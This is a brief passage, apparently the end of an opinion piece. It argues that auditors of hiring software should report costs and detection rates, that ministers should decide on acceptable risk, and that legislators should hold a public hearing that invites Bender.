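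Neither panel should decide how much inequality or danger is acceptable. The auditors can report how much a stricter test would cost suppliers and how many unfair tools it would catch. Ministers can then make the choice and answer to voters for it. If the government wants to know whether employers should use such software at all, it needs a public hearing before legislators, and Bender should be one of the first people they invite.
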